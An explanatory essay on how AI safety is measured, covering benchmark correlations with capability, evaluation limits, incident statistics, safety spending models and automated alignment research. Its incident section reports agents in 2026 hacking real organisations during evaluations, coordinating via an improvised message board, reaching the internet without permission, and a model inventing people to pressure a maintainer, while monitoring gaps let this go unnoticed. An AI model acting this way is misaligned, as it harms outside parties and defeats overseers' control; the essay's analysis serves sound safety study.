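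Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was close to −0.9 for WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for making weapons, because more capable models knew more and so appeared less safe. A developer could therefore report progress on TruthfulQA just by training a larger model, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

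The choice of formula could determine how closely a measure follows general ability. Researchers often test whether a model's confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong. One measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's stated probability and the actual outcome. It improves when the model gets more answers right, and it followed general ability closely. Calibration error compares the model's confidence with how often it is right at that level of confidence. A model that knows very little can do well on this measure by reporting low confidence, and the measure followed ability only weakly.

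A benchmark can measure safety even if its scores correlate highly with models' capabilities. A medical chatbot that makes fewer mistakes because it knows more medicine is safer for patients. But the correlation undermines the claim that safety work produced the improvement, which is the claim that matters for finding out what a safety budget has achieved. Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on properties that do not improve automatically as models become more capable.

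The models in that study are long out of date, and the correlations may have changed. Some newer benchmarks take account of the problem. Scale AI says its test differs from WMDP because WMDP measures what a model knows, not how well its safeguards hold. Artificial Analysis plots its Safety Index and, separately, the refusal rate against its measure of intelligence. The separate plot is useful because the two halves of the index could relate differently to intelligence. A model needs no ability to refuse everything, but it may need a good deal to recognise that an alarming question is harmless.

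### From a test result to a claim of safety

Even a well-designed test supports only a limited conclusion. Palia, Gully and Brooks, who work at Microsoft, use "illusion of evaluation" for the mistake of treating a result as evidence for more than the testers measured. They describe six points at which the argument from a risk to a decision can break:

- The evaluators overlook a risk that the particular product creates. A security assistant can summarise its scans accurately and never mention that it did not scan the most important computers.
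- The test is too unlike real use.
- Readers mistake the failure rate in a search for failures for the rate in ordinary use.
- The testers check what the model said and not what happened. An agent's statement that it has issued a refund doesn't show that the customer got any money.
- Someone applies a result from one set-up to another.
- Evidence that is good enough for one decision is used for a different one.

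Anthropic's contractor gap is an example of the fifth, because tests with the filter on gave no evidence about exchanges when it was off.

Products built on another company's model raise the same problem more often. A developer may have tested a model thoroughly as a chatbot before a second company gives it access to email, files and payments. The second company can't assume that the safety results still apply, because the product may have new ways of causing harm, or access controls that make some of the model's failures harmless. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026) reports that a study of 30 AI agents by Leon Staufer of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found no internal safety results disclosed for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Some of the companies may have run tests without disclosing them, but customers have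 no way to tell.

The sixth point explains why a very low failure rate matters more for some decisions than for others. The rarity of the one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's newer filter hardly matters when deciding whether to repair it. Palia and colleagues argue that a single verified case of real help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify restricting a model, however rare such cases are. The choice between two filters does depend on their failure rates, provided that the same sort of people attacked both.

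Palia and colleagues propose that evaluators write a short record for each claim, stating which version of the product they tested, what the evidence supports, what it leaves open and which decision depends on it. They based the proposal on their own experience and on earlier research, and have not shown that such records lead to better decisions. They admit that the record could become "compliance theater" if companies reward people for filling it in. Provan and Rae call this kind of paperwork safety clutter.

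An honest record of the red-teaming of Anthropic's newer filter might include the conclusion that people who attack as the company's testers did will rarely succeed while the filter is on. It would also include the questions the tests left open, which are how well better attackers would do and whether the answers would be of any use to them. Together with the figures on refusals and computing use, this evidence is enough to justify replacing the old filter. Releasing a far more capable model behind the same filter is a different decision, because each attack the filter missed could do much more damage, even if it stopped just as many as before.

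## Incidents and accident rates as measures of safety

Testers learn how a safeguard performs against the attacks they try. Counting the harm that occurs seems more direct, since safety work is supposed to prevent harm. If one developer's models cause fewer accidents than another's, its safety work is presumably better. American construction companies have judged their own safety by accident rates for nearly 50 years, long enough for researchers to check how well the measure works.

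### Injury rates in construction

The usual measure of workplace safety is the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). A company multiplies its number of recordable injuries by 200,000 and divides by the hours its employees worked. Since 100 full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, a rate of 1 means roughly one injury per 100 workers per year. An injury is recordable if, for example, it needs more than first aid or keeps someone from their normal work. The rate gives a cut that needs four stitches the same weight as a death, and it leaves out near misses, such as a falling girder that hits no one. Clients nevertheless use the rate to choose contractors, and companies use it to evaluate managers.

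*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the total recordable incident rate (TRIR) reliably measures safety. It used monthly counts of injuries, deaths and hours worked from ten construction companies.

If every hour of work carries the same tiny chance of an injury, the number of injuries in a year follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of rare and independent events. The number then varies by chance even when the company's safety doesn't change. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a total recordable incident rate (TRIR) of 1.00, but the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of underlying rates that fit the record) runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If the company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate doubles, but chance could easily explain the difference.

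Chance can also explain differences between larger companies' injury rates. In one of the paper's examples, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and another with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8. If the two were equally safe, the first company's rate would still be at least this much higher about one time in seven. To report a rate of 1.0 reliably to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or a year's work by 150,000 people.

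Hallowell and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to each company's past rates and checked how well it predicted later ones. They concluded that changes in TRIR were 96% to 98% random, and that a company would need at least 100 months of data to make reasonable predictions. They also found no discernible association between TRIR and deaths. This contradicts an old assumption in industrial safety that minor and fatal accidents occur in fixed proportions and have the same causes. Under that assumption, a company that prevents minor accidents will also prevent deaths.

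The reported amount of data is doubtful. The paper gives 3.26 trillion hours over 15 years, which would require ten companies to have more than 100 million full-time workers between them. Hallowell and colleagues' 2020 version gives over 3 trillion hours over 17 years, which is hardly more plausible. Perhaps "trillion" should be "billion". The confidence intervals don't depend on the total, but the finding about deaths does, because deaths are so rare that a smaller sample could miss a real association.

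If a company's underlying safety hardly changes, nearly all the variation in its injury rate will be random, even if its long-run average is a fair guide to how dangerous its sites are. So the study shows that a difference between two companies' rates over a year or two usually means very little. It doesn't show that injuries have no causes or that safety work can't prevent them.

AI developers have far fewer serious incidents than construction companies have injuries. Suppose two equally safe developers have four serious incidents between them in a year. The chance that each has two is only 37.5%. More often, one will have three or four, and people will call it the more dangerous company.

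### The rule of three

For the worst harms, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, there is nothing to count. A record of zero is still informative, and statisticians have a simple rule for working out how much it can establish. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, p, in each of n independent trials. The chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

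(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the risk were any higher, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n trials would be more than 95%.

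Suppose a society will tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a given developer causes a catastrophe. Showing from the accident record alone that the risk is no higher would require 3 ÷ 0.0001, or 30,000, company-years without a catastrophe. Ten companies would need 3,000 years to accumulate that many. If the ten have operated for three years without a catastrophe, their 30 company-years rule out only a yearly risk above about 10% per company, which is a thousand times the tolerated level.

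Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that every trial carries the same risk. Developers replace their models every few months, so last year's record is about different models, and each new one may be able to do more damage. Companies also borrow methods from one another and may share the same flaws. If they do, ten companies operating for a year provide less evidence than ten independent trials would. The clean record is still good evidence against the most alarming estimates. For example, a risk of 50% per company per year is hard to reconcile with 30 company-years without an incident. But the record is compatible with a risk of either 5% or 0.01%, so we need other evidence to tell which is closer to the truth.

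### Why the method works better for cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. Road crashes were killing about 1.09 Americans per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are far more common, at about 77 reported per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for the injury rate. The same fleet could do that in about two months.

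Driverless cars have since travelled far enough for researchers to compare their actual crash rates with those of human drivers. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's cars with nobody at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. The researchers worked for Waymo, though the study was peer-reviewed. Even this distance is too short to compare deaths, because at the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human driving would result in only about 0.6 deaths on average over that distance.

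The comparison works because a mile is a reasonable unit of exposure, human drivers provide a benchmark, and people outside the company usually notice a serious crash. AI developers have no equivalent unit, because a short conversation about chemistry homework and a model's 30-hour attempt to break into a computer each count as one use but carry very different risks. Outsiders also cannot count on noticing when something has gone wrong, as the events of 2026 showed.

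### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests of hacking ability. These tests are meant to run in sandboxes, where all the targets are fictional.

OpenAI already had monitoring that could have warned it about the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company monitored models' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in the evaluations that led to the attack. It had also left many of its customer protections out of those evaluations to find out what the models could do. Later tests showed that ChatGPT's standard set-up and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of evaluation.

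OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Staff rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

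The company's safety work had therefore detected the problem several times, but no one had acted on it adequately. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigation provides valuable outside evidence about the models, but much weaker evidence about the company. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's internal investigation. The account of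 the missed warnings therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

Anthropic, by contrast, had noticed nothing when it began searching its own records, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and by the next day had identified three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins either. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

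In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Anthropic says it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, and its audits before release had not shown that the models might behave so badly.

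Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models kept describing their targets as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. A table of AI accidents by cause compiled in August would have needed revising a few weeks later.

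Other testers had similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test in July, and the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project. According to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, it invented people to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack failed. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

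The contractor gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters is different because an accident count would have included it only if someone had exploited it and been found out.

OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's filters both failed because the companies had not applied them everywhere they were needed. A developer could measure this directly by recording what share of its models' activity each safeguard covers. Hallowell and colleagues make a similar recommendation for construction, which is to replace counts of injuries, which are rare, with frequent measurements of the safety system itself. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools, so monitoring should cover 100% of that activity.

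### Why a careful company can have a worse record

In its ratings that July, the Future of Life Institute ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta fourth among nine companies. All three have since disclosed that their models hacked real systems. Someone who judged developers by their incidents might conclude that the experts' ranking should be reversed.

But the number of incidents on the public record depends on several things besides how safe a company is. It also depends on how much testing the company does, what share of its incidents it detects and whether it discloses them. Consider two imaginary developers that both disclose everything they find:

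| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs in a year | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Actual incidents | 5 | 10 |
| Actual incidents per 100,000 runs | 5 | 20 |
| Share of incidents detected | 80% | 10% |
| Incidents disclosed | 4 | 1 |

Company B has four times as many incidents per run, but its public record looks four times better. If it detected even fewer of its incidents, its record would look better still.

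This explanation fits Anthropic well. Its incidents became public because it searched for them and published what it found, and a company that had never reread its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose. The explanation is much less convincing for OpenAI, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack when OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. The public would have known about it even if OpenAI had never looked.

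The incidents show that the top-rated company could go about seven months without noticing that one of its models had attacked an outside organisation. They do not prove that the experts ranked the companies wrongly. The company's C+ did not mean it was safe, and the reviewers had already criticised how even the leading companies assessed risk. Finding out whether a lower-rated company is worse would require an equally thorough search of its records.

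A rate per run would correct for differences in the amount of testing, but someone would have to decide which runs to include. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. All four incidents together involved seven runs, and the broader search covered 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of about one run per 69 million transcripts. Both calculations are correct, but a company that wanted to look safe would publish the second, which makes attacks seem almost 3,000 times rarer. The rates differ mainly because the broader search included vast numbers of transcripts from work in which an attack was much less likely.

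Imperfect detection also weakens the rule of three, which assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. If a search catches only half of all incidents, finding none is consistent with a true rate twice as high, about 6/n. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first-stage scan had flagged. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check, but it is weak evidence of how well the search would find an unfamiliar kind of incident.

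### Near misses, databases and reporting duties

Near misses are events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. They are more common than disasters and can reveal a weakness before anyone suffers from it. METR (2026) published two of its own. In March attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used it to spend a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes it lost no sensitive information, but the incidents led it to spend more on security.

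The number of reported near misses is an ambiguous measure of safety, however, because it can rise either when a company becomes more dangerous or when its staff become more willing to report problems. The construction study also gives a reason to doubt that preventing many small events will prevent a rare disaster. Concentrating on near misses that could have been catastrophic would be better than counting them all.

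Researchers can learn more from a single near miss by replaying it. Anthropic restarted the UK institute's test many times from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. In a separate simulation based on Anthropic's own incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

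Replays avoid the problem of small numbers because they turn one event into enough trials to compare models. They are good evidence about whether a developer has fixed a known fault, but they can't show how often a model would get into that situation or what else it might do. In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the 30% implies for real systems.

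Incident databases collect cases from many companies, so each can learn from the others' failures. The summer's events show how useful this can be, because Anthropic might not have searched its records if OpenAI had kept quiet. But a database is a poor basis for calculating accident rates, because it contains only what companies, victims and journalists have made public, and its editors decide what counts as an incident. The OECD's database of AI incidents, for example, has an entry about Anthropic's attempt to hire safety specialists.

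Independent investigations can supply details that a database entry lacks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should establish which safeguards were active, whether training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information, which gives it a much better chance of establishing these things than its six days at OpenAI did.

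However, both companies invited METR in, and an invited investigator has to consider whether it will be invited again. METR says its investigators were aware that their report might discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

Legal duties to report incidents would help, because a company that disclosed a failure would no longer look worse than a competitor that was free to stay silent. How much they help depends largely on what companies have to report. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, as enacted, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that broke into another company's computers would not meet that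 test unless somebody was hurt.

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery also gives companies no reason to look for incidents. To make incident reports comparable, regulators would have to require companies to keep transcripts of their models' work and search them regularly. They would also have to specify how thorough the search must be, since a company that stopped after a search like Anthropic's first one could, in good faith, have reported three incidents and missed the fourth.

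## Cost per unit of risk reduced

A developer's safety programme includes filters, monitoring, security and research, and managers have to decide which of them should get the next $10 million. A filter's refusal rate doesn't help them compare it with better locks on a data centre. But all these activities have a common purpose, which is to make severe harm less likely, so managers can in principle compare them by cost-effectiveness:

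cost-effectiveness = reduction in the probability of harm / cost

Despite its name, cost-effectiveness measures efficiency, not effectiveness. People often invert the ratio of risk reduced to cost and quote the cost of removing one percentage point of risk, so a lower figure is better.

### What counts as a cost

Safety work costs money for salaries, equipment and outside testers. It also uses computing power that could have served customers or trained better models. It can delay a release, which reduces the company's revenue and makes users wait. It can also make a model less useful, for example when a filter blocks harmless questions. These costs overlap, so an evaluator has to avoid counting the same loss twice. If a company takes chips from its research teams, the evaluator should count either the value of the chips or the delay to research, but not both.

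In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) measures both computing power and delay by the services that customers lose. In his model, a developer starts with 50% of its computing power in research on better models, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Taking computing power from customers to do more safety research reduces their services at once, while taking it from research on better models delays those models. Gan assumes that halving the computing power for research slows it by only about 29%, so a large cut can cause a fairly modest delay. In his baseline, customers lose less service overall when the computing power is taken from them, provided they would get more than about 63.5% of the total once the period of rapid research ends. Otherwise, they lose less when it is taken from research on better models.

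Gan then calculates that if customers give up the equivalent of about 2.1 months of average services, and the company does much of the extra safety research early, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. That is a reduction of about 11 percentage points per month of lost services in the first case and about 5 in the second. Gan assumes both starting probabilities rather than estimating them, so anyone who wants to use his results first has to estimate how likely catastrophe is without the extra research.

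### Two measures compared

Suppose a company's models have a 2% chance per year of causing severe harm, and the company can afford one of two safety measures.

| | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $10 million | $100 million |
| Risk removed | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Cost per point removed | $20 million | about $71 million |
| Risk remaining | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Effective if people tolerate 0.7% | No | Yes |
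| Effective if people tolerate 1.6% | Yes | Yes |

A is more than three times as efficient as B. But if people will tolerate a risk of at most 0.7%, only B is effective. If they will tolerate 1.6%, both are effective, and the company can save $90 million by choosing A.

The company has to decide whether to pay another $90 million to remove another 0.9 percentage points, or $100 million a point. It can't reach 0.6% cheaply by buying A three times, because a second copy of the same filter stops few attacks that the first one missed. The extra spending is justified if severe harm would cost society $20 billion, which makes each point worth $200 million, but A is the better buy if the harm would cost $5 billion, which makes each point worth only $50 million.

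The cost per point of risk removed also depends on which safety measures the company already uses. Measure A costs $10 million and, used alone, cuts a 2% risk by a quarter, or 0.5 percentage points, which works out to $20 million a point. Measure B alone cuts the same risk by 70%, to 0.6%. If A removes the same share of whatever risk is left, adding it to B lowers the risk from 0.6% to 0.45%. A then removes only 0.15 points, at about $67 million a point.

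### Errors by a factor of ten

The costs in the example are easy to find out, but the amounts of risk removed are estimates, and they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. B can't remove ten times as much as the company thinks, because there are only two points to remove. But either measure could remove a tenth as much:

| | Cost per point, A | Cost per point, B | More efficient | Risk left by A | Risk left by B |
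|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both estimates right | $20 million | $71 million | A | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| A removes a tenth as much | $200 million | $71 million | B | 1.95% | 0.6% |
| B removes a tenth as much | $20 million | $714 million | A | 1.5% | 1.86% |
| Both remove a tenth as much | $200 million | $714 million | A | 1.95% | 1.86% |

The ranking changes only if the company has overestimated A by at least 3.6 times as much as B. Suppose that each true figure is uniformly distributed on a logarithmic scale between a tenth of the estimate and the full estimate, and that the two errors are independent. B would then be more efficient about 10% of the time. If the company overestimated both measures by the same factor, the ranking would not change.

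The judgement that B is effective is much more sensitive to errors in the estimates. B has to remove 1.3 percentage points to bring the risk down to 0.7%, so it fails if it removes 8% less than the company estimated. A company with rough estimates may therefore have good reason to believe that A is more efficient without having much reason to believe that B is safe enough.

The reason an estimate is wrong also matters. A and B could remove a tenth as much risk as estimated because they worked badly, or because they worked as expected but the original risk was only 0.2% a year. The cost per point would be the same in both cases. In the second, however, A would leave a risk of 0.15% and B 0.06%, and the company would have met either tolerance without buying anything.

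### How grant-makers estimate risk reduced per dollar

Organisations that fund work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, have tried to estimate what it costs to reduce that risk, often in dollars per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point). *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, an essay commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, reviews nine ways to decide how much risk reduction a grant should buy. It rates randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. It calls Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result among everyone who contributed, "even more impossible", because calculating them requires knowing what would have happened without each combination of contributors.

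The essay lists estimating the reduction in risk directly as feasible "with effort", but its recommendation is only "maybe". Such an estimate usually means multiplying several guesses. For example, an author might guess that AI has a 5% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, that a well-funded research field could remove a tenth of this risk, and that a $10 million grant would provide a hundredth of the funding the field needs. The grant would then reduce the risk by half a basis point (0.005 percentage points), at a cost of $20 million per basis point. If each of the three guesses could be three times too high or too low, the true cost could be anywhere from about $0.7 million to $540 million per basis point.

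The essay recommends using sanity checks and estimating intermediate outputs, such as how many researchers a grant would train. Intermediate outputs are easier to estimate correctly, but somebody still has to judge how much a trained researcher reduces the risk. The essay recommends expert intuition only in moderation, and does not really recommend copying other funders' standards.

Some funders avoid the problem by comparing grants with one another. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety formerly called Open Philanthropy, says it can typically point outside donors to grants that it believes are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation it advises. This helps a donor who has already decided to fund AI safety, but it doesn't show how much risk a grant removes per dollar. The better grants would cost $20 million to $50 million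 per basis point of risk removed if the marginal grant costs $100 million per basis point, but they would achieve nothing if the marginal grant achieves nothing.

### Jones's model of optimal spending

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones considers how much risk reduction is worth to the people at risk. He notes that US government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

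In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. Spending reduces the risk according to a formula that, in simpler notation, is:

remaining risk = δ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)ᵐ]

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and m is total spending measured in years of GDP. ξ is the effectiveness of spending, defined as the fraction of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending one year's GDP then lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, a second year's GDP lowers it to about 0.63%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

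As spending rises, each further dollar removes less risk and takes away consumption that people value more. Spending is at its best level when the value of the risk removed by one more dollar equals the value of the consumption given up. In his baseline case, Jones finds that the best level is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with parameter values drawn from wide ranges. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations, but it was zero in 33.1%. Jones gives no value to future generations in these calculations.

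The best level of spending depends heavily on ξ, which Jones assumed because nobody has measured it. If a year's GDP would eliminate only 20% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best level falls to 7.2% of GDP. If it would eliminate 80%, less spending is needed, and the best level is 12.5%, also below the baseline. If spending is one-fifth as effective as in the baseline, the best level is zero.

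The baseline result also seems too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce each person's risk of death by 0.33 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000. The March 2025 version of the paper appears to measure spending in units of ten years' income but enter the value of a life, about 180 years of consumption, as 180 of those units instead of 18. With matching units, even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, so the best level of spending at the baseline would be zero. The simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably too high too.

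Jones's simpler point about the value of life still holds after this correction. If money could remove the whole 1% risk, paying up to about 12% of GDP a year for ten years would be worthwhile. But that is the most people should be willing to pay to remove the whole risk, and it doesn't show that anyone could remove it for that amount.

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similarly high figure in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). They find that a planner acting in society's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even using the low risk estimates they attribute to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". However, their calculation assumes that the spending removes the risk entirely. It shows how much safety would be worth, but the claim of underinvestment also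 requires evidence that more spending would make AI safer.

### Better techniques or a larger safety budget

Jones's planner can spend as much as the calculation recommends, but people who want a particular developer to be safer are limited to what the company is willing to give up. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes this as a trade-off between an AI system's safety and its usefulness to the developer. Usefulness can mean several things, including how fast the developer makes progress. In that sense, a safety measure might reduce usefulness as much as slowing all the company's staff and computing power by 20% would.

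In this model, safety can increase either because researchers invent techniques that remove more risk for the same sacrifice or because someone persuades the developer to sacrifice more. If the company in the earlier example will spend only $10 million, it can buy measure A and remove 0.5 points. It could remove 1.4 points if researchers found a way to match measure B's effect for $10 million, or if the company raised its safety budget to $100 million.

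The model works best for what Redwood Research calls a "rushed reasonable developer", a company that shares the aims and beliefs of the person who wants more safety but is under pressure, perhaps from a reckless competitor a year behind. It will choose whatever removes the most risk for what it is able to give up. Progress in making models more capable can increase how much such a company gives up for safety, because a bigger lead lets it sacrifice more speed. Redwood Research adds that the effect is weaker in practice, since advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

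The model can also work when the developer cares less about safety. Suppose valuable employees threaten to quit unless the company does more, and it agrees to make changes up to a certain total cost. If the employees can choose the changes, they will pick those that remove the most risk for that cost. Because they work at the company, they can also check whether it keeps its word.

The model fails when the company acts mainly to satisfy people who have different beliefs about safety, such as regulators, the public or poorly informed staff. Suppose a third measure, C, costs $10 million like A and removes only 0.1 points of risk, but produces an impressive public report. A company that wants to reduce risk will choose A, but one that wants to end a public controversy may choose C, and could spend a larger budget on more reports. Rae and Provan described the same incentive in ordinary workplaces.

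Better-informed outsiders don't necessarily solve this. Outside risk assessors have to concentrate on points they can justify to their audience, so the company will concentrate on them too. Legislators who require a particular safeguard have to choose it in advance, make sure someone can verify it, and get it past the companies' lobbyists. A legal limit on total risk would leave companies free to find the cheapest way to meet it, but one Redwood Research author doubts that such a limit would work as intended. He expects developers to impose a 10% or 20% yearly risk of an AI takeover, which regulators would never knowingly permit. If a company then certified that it was below the limit, he would almost surely conclude that its risk assessment was wrong.

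He suggests two responses. People can try to make companies care more about risk and then steer that concern towards useful measures. Or they can campaign for particular measures, chosen partly by how easy it would be to get a company to accept them, since a cheap measure may be harder to win than an expensive one that is easy to explain and check.

Redwood Research gives no data on how often companies are in each situation, though it thinks the cases in which the model fails may well matter more. The model also assumes that a well-meaning developer knows which measures remove the most risk for their cost. Estimates of this may be wrong by a factor of ten, so even a developer that shares all one's aims could choose the wrong measures.

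### Automated safety research

Safety research could become much more efficient if AI systems did some of it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker model as its teacher. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and reached 0.23. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in another five days for about $18,000, or $22 per hour of each copy's work.

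The gain did not carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that one of the best methods improved the model by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, but also note that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

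Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten kinds of misbehaviour:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs
- giving in to jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
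- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five Claude agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about 30 minutes training a small open model with it, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. The score was the share of the gap the method closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Chen and colleagues gave a method a combined score of zero unless it improved every benchmark, and disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

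Anthropic reports in its summary that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and these gains held for models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods generally improved results in simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour as well.

#### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%.

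Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at leading AI companies might also have produced better proposals.

The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the humans $150, but the agents worked for much longer, so the total costs would be similar. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the chips used in training, and one human proposal that took eight hours would cost $1,200. The agents produced a tested method for this money, whereas the human proposal was an untested idea.

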